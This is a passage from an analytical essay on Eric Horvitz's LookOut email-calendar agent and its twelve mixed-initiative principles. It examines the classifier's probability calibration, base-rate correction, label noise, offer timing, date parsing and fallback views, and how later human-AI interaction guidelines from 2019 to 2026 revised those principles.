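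The Reuters experiments also suggest that 500 relevant messages were plenty. When Dumais and colleagues kept the irrelevant examples but only a tenth of the relevant ones, accuracy in the ten largest categories fell only from 92% to 89.6%, and about 20 examples per category were enough for stable results. But intentions vary from reader to reader, unlike the topic of a news story, so LookOut's accuracy at guessing them may have been well below these figures.

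### Turning the score into a probability

A score of 0.66 is not a probability, and the decision rule can't use it. Platt (1999) argued that a classifier should output a calibrated probability so that other calculations can build on it. A program is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen: of the messages to which it gives 0.7, about 70% turn out to be relevant. Standard SVMs provide no such number, so Platt trained the SVM first and then fitted an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, that converts a score f into a probability:

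p = 1 / (1 + exp(A × f + B))

The program chooses A and B to make the known labels as likely as possible. If A were −2 and B were 0, a message exactly on the boundary would get a probability of 0.5, one with a score of 1 would get 0.88, and one with a score of −1 would get 0.12. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later proposed a more reliable way to fit the curve.

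Dumais and colleagues used this step, and so did Priorities. Horvitz writes only that LookOut's SVM procedure outputs a likelihood, but the program almost certainly used the same curve.

LookOut compares the probability its classifier gives each message with a threshold, so the probabilities have to be accurate. A correct ranking would be enough for a program that only sorted an inbox by urgency, but a classifier that ranks every message correctly can still make LookOut open the calendar when it should stay silent, if its probabilities are too high. A user could compensate by adjusting the thresholds until LookOut behaved well, but Horvitz's calculation was meant to replace that trial and error.

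### When most mail is not about meetings

LookOut was likely to be badly calibrated because half of its training messages were relevant to the calendar, a higher share than in almost anyone's real mail. If only 10% of a user's messages are relevant, a curve fitted to the training set will give probabilities that are much too high.

For example, suppose 100 messages in the training set have scores near 0.7. If the curve fits, 70 are relevant and 30 are not, which is 14% of the 500 relevant messages and 6% of the 500 irrelevant ones. Now suppose 1,000 real messages include 100 relevant ones and 900 irrelevant ones. If each kind is worded as it was in the training set, 14 relevant and 54 irrelevant messages will score near 0.7. The true probability that one of these is relevant is 14 out of 68, or about 0.21. Without a correction, LookOut would open 68 calendar windows for these messages, and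 54 would be unwanted.

The general correction multiplies the odds. For a training set that is half relevant, and real mail of which a share r is relevant,

true odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [r / (1 − r)]

where s is the classifier's stated probability. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. When r is 10%, the second factor is 1/9, so the true odds are even and the true probability is 0.5.

| Classifier's stated probability | True probability if 10% of mail is relevant | True probability if 30% is relevant |
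|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, and mail that is 10% relevant, LookOut should stay silent at a stated probability of 0.7, ask at 0.9, and act without asking only above about 0.955. Without the correction, it would act in all of these cases. At a stated probability of 0.9, using the invented utilities from the worked example, the expected utility is 0.65 for acting and 0.77 for asking.

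The error also differs from person to person. If 30% of a manager's mail is about meetings, a predicted probability of 0.9 justifies opening the calendar, and 0.7 justifies asking a question. A single default classifier would therefore annoy people with few meetings much more than people with many.

The correction is easy for anyone who knows r. In Platt's formula, adding 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) to B converts a curve fitted to mail in which 50% of messages are relevant into one suited to mail in which 10% are. In naive Bayes, the share of relevant messages is a separate term that a programmer can replace. Horvitz's paper does not report whether he made any such correction, or what share of real mail was relevant to the calendar. Horvitz and colleagues also trained Priorities on roughly equal halves, about 1,500 messages in all.

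### Learning from the user's own calendar

LookOut could also correct itself by learning from each user. It kept the messages a person read and labeled a message relevant if the user opened the calendar or a scheduling tool within a set time after opening it. Horvitz and Jacobs describe an alternative in which a message counts as relevant if the user schedules anything while it is the active window, however long that takes. In one version, messages that the user never connects with scheduling in any viewing become the irrelevant examples. The program retrained in the background, on exit, on a schedule or after a given number of new cases, and it could drop old cases once it had enough recent ones.

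This would gradually reduce the base-rate error if the program stored irrelevant messages in their natural proportion. After 2,000 real messages, 200 of them relevant, the pool would contain 700 relevant messages out of 3,000, or 23%. Once the original 1,000 had expired, the share would be 10%.

Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, call this kind of learning *in-stream supervision*, meaning that the labels come from the user's ordinary behavior. They write that LookOut assumes that when a user opens the calendar soon after viewing a message, the content of that message is related to the goal of reviewing the calendar.

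That assumption can be wrong in two ways. A person may open a newsletter, remember a dentist's appointment and check the calendar, and LookOut will store the newsletter as relevant. Another person may read Bob's invitation on the way into a meeting and schedule the lunch an hour later, and a short time window will miss the connection. A longer window catches more late cases but also more coincidences. Horvitz does not report how long LookOut's window was.

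Even small error rates matter when relevant mail is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are relevant, and that the user opens the calendar within the window after 60 of them and, for unrelated reasons, after 27 (3%) of the other 900. LookOut then stores 87 messages as relevant, nearly a third of them wrongly.

The 40 messages it misses cause a different problem. If the delay has nothing to do with the content, even an invitation that every reader wants to schedule gets a positive label only 60% of the time. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would never assign such a message a probability above 0.6. With the upper threshold at 0.7, LookOut would never open the calendar without asking.

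People often put off acting on email. *Characterizing Reading Time on Enterprise Emails* (Li, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2020) studied two weeks of logs from about 1.07 million users of a web email service. Rereads made up 33% of reading actions, and people reread 37.4% of the messages written by humans. In interviews, senior employees and managers said they skimmed their mail, flagged some of it and came back later. The patent's alternative, which counts any scheduling during any viewing of a message, would catch many of these cases.

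A harder problem is that the labels record what people did, while the decision rule depends on what they would welcome. Horvitz and Jacobs had argued that many people avoid scheduling programs because entering an appointment takes so many steps. If so, those people would rarely open the calendar after reading an invitation, and LookOut would learn to stay silent for the users it could help most.

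LookOut's own actions could also make the labels less accurate. Horvitz does not say whether a calendar opened by the program counted as a sign of relevance. If it did, each calendar LookOut opened unnecessarily would count as evidence that the user had wanted it. The user's "sure" or "nah" in reply to a question would be a much more reliable label, but Horvitz does not describe using the replies that way.

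Kapoor and Horvitz consider in-stream supervision often infeasible, because many states of mind leave no visible sign such as an open calendar. The alternative is to ask people, and they measured the burden of doing so. Over two weeks, their program, BusyBody, asked 37 Microsoft employees whether they were too busy to be interrupted, and used the answers to learn to predict this. Each person had one of four versions. One asked at random times. Another asked when its estimated probability that the person was busy fell between 0.25 and 0.75. A third, decision-theoretic version asked only when the expected improvement in later predictions outweighed the cost of the question, which the researchers set at $2 for a busy person and $1 for anyone else. The fourth used the same calculation and could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the person's situation.

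| How BusyBody chose when to ask | Questions per day | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| When uncertain | 19.7 | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| By expected value | 16.2 | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| By expected value, setting old answers aside | 4.7 | 69.8% | 4.9 |

The version that set old answers aside reached a similar accuracy with far fewer questions, and it asked almost nothing in the second week. That is good evidence that careful timing reduces the burden of explicit questions. But each group had only nine or ten people, and the annoyance ratings also cover the roughly two random questions an hour that everyone received so the researchers could test the predictions. Even so, 24 of the 36 people who answered a survey afterward would have preferred the questions to stop after a short training phase. LookOut's labels were noisier, but collecting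 them took no effort from the user.

### How long to wait before offering

A correct guess can still come too early or too late. If the calendar appears while the user is reading the first line of Bob's message, it covers the text the user needs to judge the offer. If it appears too late, the user may already have opened it by hand.

Horvitz instrumented LookOut to measure how long users waited between opening a message and clicking to invoke the service, and he collected data from "several users." The wait grew with message length along a sigmoid, rising slowly for short messages, faster for medium ones and then leveling off. His graph shows one user's data, for messages of up to 2,500 bytes and waits of up to ten seconds.

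LookOut used a default version of this relationship to decide how long to wait before offering help. In learning mode, it could also fit a personal model to cases it had stored while the user invoked it by hand. The personal model was piecewise linear, meaning a chain of straight lines that roughly follows the curve. For example, a model with invented numbers might wait two seconds for messages up to 300 bytes, add a second for every further 250 bytes, and stay at eight seconds from 1,800 bytes upward. It would wait 4.8 seconds for a 1,000-byte message. Users could also choose a fixed delay instead.

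Horvitz and Jacobs also say the program should count only the new text in a message, not the earlier messages copied below it, and should have a minimum and a maximum delay. It could record how many dates and times the message mentions and where the first one appears, since a reader may be ready for the calendar as soon as they reach "Thursday."

The numbers on the graph support that last idea. A message of 2,500 bytes contains roughly 400 words, and a person can read perhaps 40 words in ten seconds. People who clicked within ten seconds had clearly not read all of a message that long, although Horvitz and Jacobs describe the delay as a way to wait until the user has finished reading. They had probably skimmed until they found the proposal. If so, the position of the date should predict the right moment better than the message's length, and the curve levels off because length stops mattering.

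A larger gap is that the study includes only people who wanted the service. Their clicks show when someone who intends to schedule is ready to do so, but provide no information about the reader of the good-luck message, who never clicks and for whom an offer is a nuisance at any moment. Clicks are also an imperfect guide to when an unrequested window would be welcome, because users choose when to click and are ready for what follows. The only direct test would be to make offers at different delays and count how many people accept, and Horvitz does not report one.

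The time a message stays open can overstate the time spent reading it. In the logs of Li and colleagues, 12% of desktop readings lasted more than three minutes, and the researchers suspected that many of these were messages left open while the person did something else. They also recorded the screens of 15 employees for an hour each, and none closed the email program during work. LookOut's measurements avoid some of this problem because they end when the user deliberately clicks, not when a window closes. A phone call between opening a message and clicking would still distort them.

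The logs also show that reading time depends on more than length. People read faster on days with more meetings, and more slowly after they had already spent a long time on email. They spent less time on a message each time they returned to it. A timing model based only on length would wait just as long when the user reopened Bob's invitation to put it in the calendar, even though the right delay then is close to zero. These logs come from a web email service in 2017, so the figures may not carry over to Outlook in 1999, but people probably had similar habits then.

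### How often LookOut guessed right

Horvitz reports no accuracy figure for the scheduling classifier and no trial of the whole system, such as a count of offers people accepted and refused, or a comparison with a simpler program that always asked.

Priorities, which Horvitz and Jacobs built in the same period, got more testing. Horvitz and colleagues ran its classifier on 250 urgent and 250 non-urgent messages and plotted how often it mistook each kind for the other at every possible threshold. One of them also rated the urgency of 200 messages that had arrived over three days, and the ratings had a 0.9 correlation with the program's estimates. That is a strong result, though it comes from a single reader who was also an author. It shows that the program put messages in roughly the right order, but not that its estimates were calibrated, because halving every estimate would leave the correlation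 at 0.9.

A comparable test of LookOut would have taken little work, because in manual mode the program could already mark its icon whenever it would have stepped in. Logging those marks alongside the user's clicks for a few weeks would have measured false positives and false negatives on real mail in its natural proportions. The only errors to allow for would have been the labeling errors described above.

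## Doing less when the details are uncertain

LookOut could assign a high probability to a reader wanting the calendar without being able to determine which page to open. "We really must have lunch soon" expresses a wish to meet but names no date, while a notice that the library closes at 5 on Thursday gives an exact time that hardly anyone would enter as an appointment. The classifier's probability, p(G|E), estimates only whether the reader wants help. LookOut used a separate parser to work out the date, and when the parser couldn't find an exact time, the program showed a wider stretch of the calendar. Horvitz called this graceful degradation and made it the eighth of his twelve principles.

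### Reading the date

The parser counted from an anchor date, the day the sender wrote the message. If a message written yesterday proposes meeting "tomorrow," the meeting is today, so LookOut opened today's page. Horvitz and Jacobs mention the date of receipt as an alternative, but prefer the date of writing because the sender chose the words with that day in mind. The anchor also matters for phrases like "next Tuesday," which probably means eight days ahead if written on a Monday and four days ahead if written on a Friday.

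LookOut then searched for common time phrases. "Later in the week," "within a couple of weeks" and "in May" each imply a range of dates. For "grab lunch" or "meet for dinner," it took the hour from a table of default times, and it used other rules to choose between a.m. and p.m. when the sender hadn't specified.

In one version of the design, the program ignores a date that has already passed. If someone writes on Wednesday about "getting together tomorrow" and the recipient opens the message on Friday, the program offers nothing. This avoids pointless offers, but it also means that some parsing errors prevent useful ones. Suppose the sender wrote on Monday, "I'm free next week. Let's meet on Wednesday." If the parser takes this to mean the Wednesday two days later, the program will offer nothing when the recipient reads the message on Thursday, although the meeting is still six days away.

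Many emails also include the earlier message they reply to. Horvitz and Jacobs suggest one possible search order: the original message first, then the subject line of the current message, then its body. That works for a reply like "Sounds good," where the only date is in the earlier message, but it works badly for "Thursday's out, how about Friday?" because the program finds Thursday first. The parser also has to count a "tomorrow" in the earlier message from the date that message was written, not the date of the reply.

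Horvitz gives no accuracy figures for the parser, but other researchers have tested the same task on email from the same years. *Understanding Temporal Expressions in Emails* (Han, Gates and Levin, 2006) used 1,196 scheduling messages from 277 MBA students who ran simulated companies in 1997 and 1998. Only about one time expression in ten was explicit, like "June 2005," compared with about a quarter in news text. Roughly half depended on the date under discussion, like the "Wednesday" that follows "next week." The first version of the program always counted from the message's timestamp and got about 50% right. A later version kept track of the date under discussion and used verb tenses to tell past from future, and it got 76% right on unseen messages.

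If LookOut's parser counted only from the sending date, it may have been closer to the 50%. The comparison is loose, since LookOut needed only one date per message but had to find the time expressions itself, while people had already marked them for Han and colleagues' program.

Other kinds of text are easier. Mazur and Dale (2008), in *What's the Date?*, matched weekday names to dates with 95.91% accuracy in a collection drawn largely from news. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) describes a rule-based program that correctly interprets 97% of time expressions in articles from the newspaper *Nikkei* when the expressions are already marked. But after an article mentions "October last year," the program may wrongly interpret a later "November" relative to the publication date. GPT-4o interpreted the marked expressions more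 accurately than the rules did.

LookOut's division of labor, with a trained classifier for the reader's intention and fixed rules for the date, also worked well in a recent experiment. In *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) used 2,000 synthetic doctors' notes containing instructions such as "MRI brain in two weeks." In their program, a neural network finds the test and its time expression, and fixed rules count forward from the date of the visit. The program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.997 for getting both the test and the date right. GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3 scored between 0.51 and 0.57, although both named the tests almost perfectly. Those are small, old models by late 2026, and GPT-4o-mini had written the notes, so the result is weak evidence about how today's best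 models would handle real email.

### From a time slot to a whole month

LookOut first tried to find an exact date and time. If it couldn't, it looked for the most relevant day, week or month and opened the calendar to that view. In this table, only the first message comes from the patents.

| Message | What the parser can establish | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| "How about lunch on Thursday?" | Day and hour | A draft appointment at noon on Thursday |
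| "Can we talk sometime Thursday?" | Day | All of Thursday |
| "Let's go over the budget next week." | Week | All of next week |
| "We should get together in May." | Month | All of May |
| "We really must have lunch soon." | Nothing definite | The current day or week |

The month view for May suits this message, because the sender has no day in mind and a reader who wants to propose one needs to see the whole month. LookOut also shows a wide view when the sender named a time but the parser couldn't work it out. The reader may then find the view less helpful than it should have been, but can still get from the right week to the right hour by hand.

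Expected value determines how wide the view should be. The numbers and calculation that follow are illustrative and don't come from Horvitz's paper or the patents. Suppose the parser has a 0.5 chance of being right about the time slot, 0.85 about the day and 0.97 about the week. A correct slot is worth 1 to the user, a correct day 0.7 because the user still has to choose the hour, and a correct week 0.4. A wrong view is worth nothing.

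| View | Chance of being right | Value if right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slot | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Day | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.595 |
| Week | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.388 |

The program should show the day. If the chance of getting the slot right rises to 0.65, the slot has the highest expected value and the program should draft the appointment. A correct slot always falls on the correct day, so the slot is the better choice if the hour has more than a 0.7 chance of being right when the day is right. In the table that chance is 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. "Lunch on Thursday" would probably meet that threshold, because noon is a good guess for lunch, but "Thursday afternoon" would not.

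LookOut's published method was a set of parsing heuristics, without a calculation like this. The patent states a general rule that the program should be only as precise as it can be with a predetermined degree of confidence. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) apply nearly the same rule to language models. Their method splits an answer into separate claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. It replaces a doubtful claim with the most specific version that clears a confidence threshold, and drops the claim if no version does. A model with low confidence in the day Amelia Earhart was born could still give the month and year. They tested five models on two sets of factual questions, and measured how many errors remained for each amount of information kept. On this measure, making claims vaguer beat deleting them by up to 36%.

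That is good evidence for saying less instead of nothing, at least for factual writing. But a fixed threshold can lead to a different choice than the expected-value calculation. With a threshold of 0.8, the program would show the day, whether the slot had a 0.5 or a 0.65 chance of being right. With a threshold of 0.9, it would show the week. The threshold makes sense if a wrong answer does damage, while the calculation above assumes that a wrong answer is only useless.

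Either method requires an estimate of how likely the date is to be right. LookOut's heuristics fell back to a wide view only when they failed to find a specific time, not when they misread the message. In "I'm free next week. Let's meet on Wednesday at 3," the parser finds a day and an hour, so it does not fall back even if it picks the wrong Wednesday.

### Recovering from a wrong guess

LookOut would sometimes guess wrong, so Horvitz tried to make its mistakes easy to correct, which is the subject of his seventh principle. The editable draft and the ever-present tray icon both served this purpose. If the parser took its date from the wrong sentence, the user could copy the right sentence to the clipboard and schedule from that. Horvitz and Jacobs also describe a menu that offers "show calendar" instead of "schedule appointment" when the program has no precise time, so the user can tell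 before clicking whether the program has found one.

The animated character's question also needed a way to end if the user was busy. Closing the message counted as a refusal. If the user did nothing, the character left after a wait that depended on the inferred probability that the user wanted help. Horvitz doesn't give the function, but presumably the wait was shorter when the probability was lower.

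That would be sensible, because the longer the user stays silent, the less likely it is that they want the calendar. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the people who want it answer within five seconds, half of the rest answer in the next five, and so on, while people who don't want it ignore the question. If the character leaves when the probability that the user wants the calendar falls below 0.4, the threshold for asking in the earlier worked example, it should wait about 9 seconds when that probability starts at 0.7, 6 seconds at 0.6, and only 1.5 seconds at 0.45. Nobody could answer in 1.5 seconds, so a real program would need a minimum wait, or would do better not to ask. LookOut's longer wait after a "hmmm" also makes sense, because the sound suggests that the user is considering the offer.

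LookOut's character behaved more humbly near a threshold, but this would not warn the user of a wrong date, because its manner depended only on the probability that the user wanted help. If a message was obviously about a meeting, the character would appear confident even if the parser had chosen the wrong week, and the user would have less reason to check.

### Is a wrong guess still close?

Horvitz writes that even when LookOut guesses incorrectly, it puts the user in an "approximately correct position in the calendar," but he offers no data for this. Han and colleagues list the kinds of ambiguity and mistake they found in email, and for each kind one can work out how far off a program would be.

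| What the sender writes | How a program could go wrong | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll be home at 2" | Chooses 2 a.m. instead of 2 p.m. | 12 hours |
| "Tomorrow," sent just after midnight by someone who hasn't gone to bed | Counts from the new date | 1 day |
| "I'm free next week. Let's meet on Wednesday" | Chooses this week's Wednesday | 1 week |
| "1/9," meaning September 1 | Chooses January 9 | Nearly 8 months |

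The claim holds for the first two rows, since the right place is on the same page or the next one. It is also fair for the third, because the user only has to move forward a week. It fails for the fourth. It also fails when the parser takes its date from something irrelevant, such as a deadline or an account of last month's meeting, because that date could be any distance from the right one.

If wrong guesses are usually close to the right slot, the case for falling back to a wider view is weaker. The calculation above gave no value to a wrong slot, but in that example there is a 0.35 chance that the parser has the right day and the wrong hour. A draft at the wrong hour saves some work, since the user only has to change the time. If such a draft is worth more than about 0.27, drafting the appointment is better than showing the day.

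That holds only if the user notices the error. Few people would save an appointment at 2 a.m., but lunch on the wrong Wednesday looks normal. So the small errors that support Horvitz's claim are not always the safe ones. The calendar window may also cover the message, which adds a step to checking the draft. With a day view, the user has to choose the hour and would probably reread the message to do so.

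If the user saves a draft with the wrong date, it can do more harm than no draft. The user misses the lunch, and the false entry may lead him or her to turn down something else. Without a draft, the user would have entered the lunch by hand or relied on memory, and would probably have looked at Bob's message again. Suppose that LookOut gets 90 drafts out of 100 right, that each correct draft saves a minute, and that the user loses an hour by missing an appointment. The correct drafts save 90 minutes, but if the user overlooks just two of the ten wrong ones, he or she loses 120. People also make mistakes when they enter appointments by hand, so the errors made with LookOut should be compared with the number they would have made anyway. Horvitz's paper contains no data on how often either kind of error occurs.

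Leaving the user to save the draft was therefore an important safeguard, but the patent describes a feature that would bypass it. Horvitz and Jacobs write that if the proposed time is already taken, the program could tell the sender that the recipient is busy and suggest another time. If the parser had misread the date, the sender would get a refusal for a day they never proposed, and the user couldn't undo that by closing a window. Horvitz's 1999 paper does not list this feature among the prototype's abilities.

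## The twelve principles and the guidelines that followed

Horvitz set out his twelve principles before describing the LookOut prototype, which he used to illustrate them. The table keeps his numbering but groups the principles by the problem each one addresses.

| Problem | Principle | In LookOut |
|---|---|---|
| Is the service worth having? | 1. Automate only where people gain real value over doing the job by hand | One click or none replaces several steps in the calendar |
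| What does the user want? | 2. Treat the user's goals and focus as uncertain, and reason about that uncertainty | A probability for each open message |
| When should the program step in? | 3. Time services to the user's attention, and consider waiting | A pause that grows with the length of the message |
| | 4. Choose the action by weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties | The two thresholds |
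| | 5. Ask when the answer would settle an important doubt, allowing for the bother | The dialog box or spoken question |
| How can the user recover from a bad guess? | 6. Let people start and stop the service directly | The tray icon, and "go away" |
| | 7. Make wrong guesses about action and timing cheap | A question that withdraws if nobody answers |
| | 8. Do less, but do it correctly, when unsure | The week view |
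| | 9. Let the user finish or correct the program's work | The editable draft |
| How should the program behave and learn? | 10. Behave like a considerate assistant | The character's nod and apology |
| | 11. Remember recent exchanges so the user can refer back to them | Almost nothing |
| | 12. Keep learning by watching | Retraining on the user's own calendar habits |

Of the twelve principles, LookOut follows principle 11 least. Horvitz wanted people to be able to refer naturally to things they had just done with the software, as in "move that lunch to Friday," but he describes no way to do this in LookOut. The prototype only partly follows principle 3, because its pause depended on the length of the message and not on what else the person was doing. The courtesies of principle 10 appeared mostly in the optional animated character.

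Horvitz did not test the principles. He saw what existing agents did badly, built a system meant to do better, and reasoned about why. To test principle 8, he could have given some people a LookOut that always guessed a time slot and others the version that fell back to a week view, then counted the corrections each group made. The paper's only measurements are timing data from several users, which are relevant to principle 3. An experienced designer's judgment has some value, especially when readers can check it against a working example. But LookOut can't confirm the principles, because Horvitz both chose its features and wrote the principles.

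### Which principles follow from the expected-utility rule

Principle 4 states the expected-utility rule in words. Principle 2 supplies the probability that the rule needs, and principle 5 adds a line for asking the user to the graph. Principles 3 and 8 follow from the same calculation when the program has more options to compare, such as opening the calendar now or in five seconds, and showing a time slot or a whole day. A designer who accepted the rule would probably arrive at these five principles without having seen the list.

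Principles 6, 7 and 9 are design advice that doesn't follow from the rule, but they change the utilities that go into it, sometimes with opposite effects. The invented utilities in the worked example put the silence/ask threshold at 0.40 and the ask/act threshold at 0.70. If the tray icon makes LookOut so easy to call that a missed offer hardly matters, u(¬A,G) might rise from 0.4 to 0.6. That raises the silence/ask threshold to 0.56, so LookOut should stay silent more often. If a single keystroke removes an unwanted draft, u(A,¬G) might rise from 0.3 to 0.5. That lowers the ask/act threshold to 0.55, so LookOut should act on its own more often.

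If both improvements are made and the question is as annoying as before, asking is never the best choice, and the program should go straight from silence to acting at a probability of about 0.56. So a designer who follows principles 6 and 7 well enough may not need principle 5. Horvitz lists the principles without discussing such interactions.

Principle 1 is stricter than the rule because Horvitz wanted the value to be significant. If its probabilities and utilities are right, a program that follows the rule can't do worse on average than one that always stays silent, because silence is always one of its options. But it may do only slightly better. A LookOut that saved 20 seconds on each of two messages a day would be better than silence, but the user would gain only 40 seconds a day in return for learning a new program and answering its questions. A designer has to judge whether the value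 is significant before setting any thresholds.

The remaining principles have little to do with the calculation. The rule works the same way with a fixed classifier as with one that keeps learning, though principle 12 should improve the probabilities if the labels are good. Good manners may raise the utility of asking by making a question less irritating, but a designer would not get the nod or the apology from a formula. The rule also treats each message separately, so it does not require remembering the previous one.

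### Horvitz's wider aims in 2007

In 2007 Horvitz wrote that research on mixed-initiative interaction was still in its infancy. LookOut had guessed at a single goal of one person, but he now wanted people and computers to reach a mutual understanding of what they were doing together, as people do when they move a large piece of furniture through a doorway. Psychologists call this *grounding*. A computer that could do this would recognize a problem, divide it into parts, work out which parts it could do better than the person, and combine the results. He still expected it to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of stepping in, and added the option of pausing to gather more information.

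One of his suggestions was a graphic that glows green when the computer follows what is going on, yellow when it is somewhat confused, and red when the collaboration is probably failing. This would have filled a gap in LookOut, which showed its intended action when the user held the cursor over its icon, but not its confidence in that action.

Horvitz's most ambitious example was a program that listens to pilots and air-traffic controllers and raises an alert when they misunderstand each other. He had in mind the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. If missing a fatal misunderstanding is 10,000 times as bad as a needless alert, the formula p* = H / (H + B) sets the threshold for an alert at a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all alerts would then be false, and crews would learn to ignore them, which would destroy the benefit that justified the low threshold. Horvitz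 offered the example as a challenge to researchers, not as a design, and he reported no experiments on any of these ideas.

### The 2019 guidelines and their test

The best-known successor to the twelve principles is the list of 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), presented at CHI twenty years after LookOut. Horvitz was one of the 13 authors. They wanted a list that designers of any product with AI features could use, and they put much more work into checking it than Horvitz had put into checking his principles in 1999.

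The team collected 168 recommendations from industry guidance, public articles and research papers. They grouped these into 35 concepts and dropped the ones that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific or not really about AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples of each guideline being applied or violated in 13 products, after which the team cut the list to 18.

For the main test, the team recruited 49 practitioners and students of interface design through mailing lists at a large software company. Each person examined one AI feature of a familiar product, such as the importance filter in an email service or the reminders in a voice assistant. The test covered 20 products in ten categories. For every guideline, participants looked for places where the product applied or violated it and rated how clear each example was, or answered that the guideline did not apply.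 After the test, 11 experts compared the old and new wordings of nine guidelines that the team had rewritten, and preferred the new wording for all but one.

The 49 participants produced 785 usable examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 answers of "does not apply." The team had already removed 73 other "does not apply" answers from people who seemed only to have failed to find an example, and had counted 20 more as violations. These changes are defensible, since the participants' comments often made the mistake clear, but without them the share of "does not apply" would be 23% instead of 14%.

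Amershi and colleagues count both applications and violations of a guideline as evidence that it is relevant, so a guideline could fail only if people found it irrelevant or confusing. The study shows that designers can understand the 18 guidelines and recognize them in many kinds of product. It did not measure whether people work faster, make fewer mistakes or feel happier with products that follow the guidelines.

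#### What the new list kept

Amershi and colleagues write that eight of their guidelines correspond to principles from 1999. They don't name the eight, but the wording makes them fairly easy to identify. Guideline 3 is about timing and guideline 5 about social norms. Guidelines 7 and 8 split principle 6 into calling the service and dismissing it. Guideline 9 is about correcting results, 12 about remembering recent interactions, and 13 about learning from the user. Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt," combines principles 5 and 8, since designers following it either clear up the doubt or offer a reduced service.

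Principles 1, 2 and 4 have no obvious successor. They cover whether the service is worth having, how likely the user is to want it, and how to choose an action given both. The team deliberately left out principle 4 because they wanted guidelines that someone could check by looking at a product's interface, and weighing costs against benefits happens inside the model. They dropped advice to be especially conservative at the start for the same reason.

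Guideline 10 is an example of what the list lost. It applies when the system is in doubt, which an outside observer can't see. One participant said it was hard to judge without using the product for a long time and knowing something of its inner workings, and nobody reported an example for either of the two social networks. The paper also says that every guideline turned up in every product category, which is inconsistent with that. Participants counted a phone keyboard as an application of the guideline because it usually offers three or four words instead of completing the text itself. If the keyboard does this however likely its top prediction is, the design is cautious but doesn't respond to doubt.

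The violations were more revealing. One navigation product couldn't find a particular restaurant and didn't suggest others nearby, although the user was obviously looking for somewhere to eat. One email service sorted messages by importance without indicating that its rankings were uncertain or asking the user for help.

Guideline 10 also doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so a designer with only the guideline has to guess. Under Horvitz's rule, a probability of 0.6 may call for silence, a question or action, depending on how bad each mistake would be. Amershi and colleagues recognized the gap and suggested that designers and model developers work it out together. A product might show several options until its model is accurate enough to act alone.

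The test also showed that principle 3 has a limited scope. The guideline on timing was among those participants most often judged not to apply, partly because many products acted only when asked. Timing matters mainly for software that acts without being asked, as LookOut did.

The list has had practical use. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a web page for designers, provides examples of each guideline, patterns for applying it and a workbook for deciding which ones to apply first. But a checklist of visible behavior comes late in product development. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) studied people who used a similar resource, Google's People + AI Guidebook. These practitioners wanted more help with the early stage, when a team is looking for ideas and deciding which problem to solve, to avoid building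 products that fail. Principle 1 concerns this early stage.

### How far researchers adopted the principles

Horvitz's list has been used longest in visual analytics, where people explore data through interactive charts while software suggests what to look at or do next. In *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 36 such systems whose creators had called them mixed-initiative. The most common principles were letting the user refine results, found in 19 systems, and adding significant value, found in 16. The researchers conclude that the field has adopted only a narrow part of the list. They expect dialog about uncertainty, direct invocation and termination, and safeguards against badly timed action to become more important as software takes on more of the work.

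These counts are rough. Two reviewers labeled each paper separately, and their labels for the principles overlapped by only 45% before they discussed their differences. This was the lowest overlap for any topic in the review. Such frequent disagreement about whether a system follows a principle means that the principles are loosely worded, the papers describe the systems poorly, or both.

Designers have also made little use of Principle 12. Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 90 systems containing 207 agents, counting human users as agents, in *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*. The software agents had little autonomy and adapted only sporadically.

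Adoption would be weak evidence for the principles, because few designers tested whether a person and the software worked better together than either did alone. Only 8 of the 36 systems that Monadjemi and colleagues reviewed had been compared with a person or a program working alone. The most common evaluation was interviews with possible users.

### Revisions for language-model agents

By 2026, software agents could write code, use other programs and keep a conversation going for weeks. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the 1999 and 2019 lists were shaped by bounded tasks, such as recommendations and search, and leave out much of what these agents do. They reviewed 106 papers published since 2019 and drew up 14 principles.

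Some of these guidelines restate Horvitz's principles. People should always be able to override an agent or adjust how much it does on its own, and agents should time interruptions to the urgency of the matter. Others cover problems that LookOut was too simple to have. Agents should not encourage unhealthy dependence, and after a failure they should explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake. Horvitz wanted systems to remember recent exchanges, while Zhu and colleagues want agents to remember the user's goals and values.

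Zhu and colleagues depart from Horvitz most clearly on taking the initiative. They advise responding by default and stepping in unasked only sparingly. Horvitz's rule has no default, because it chooses by comparing expected utilities. In his terms, a default of waiting assumes that an unwanted offer is usually worse than a missed one. Zhu and colleagues cite some evidence for that, including work by Daronnat on a collaborative game, in which an agent's failures to act damaged trust less than its wrong actions did. The assumption will be wrong for some people and some tasks, and a program with accurate utilities would do better without it. Few programs have them, so the default is a sensible fallback.

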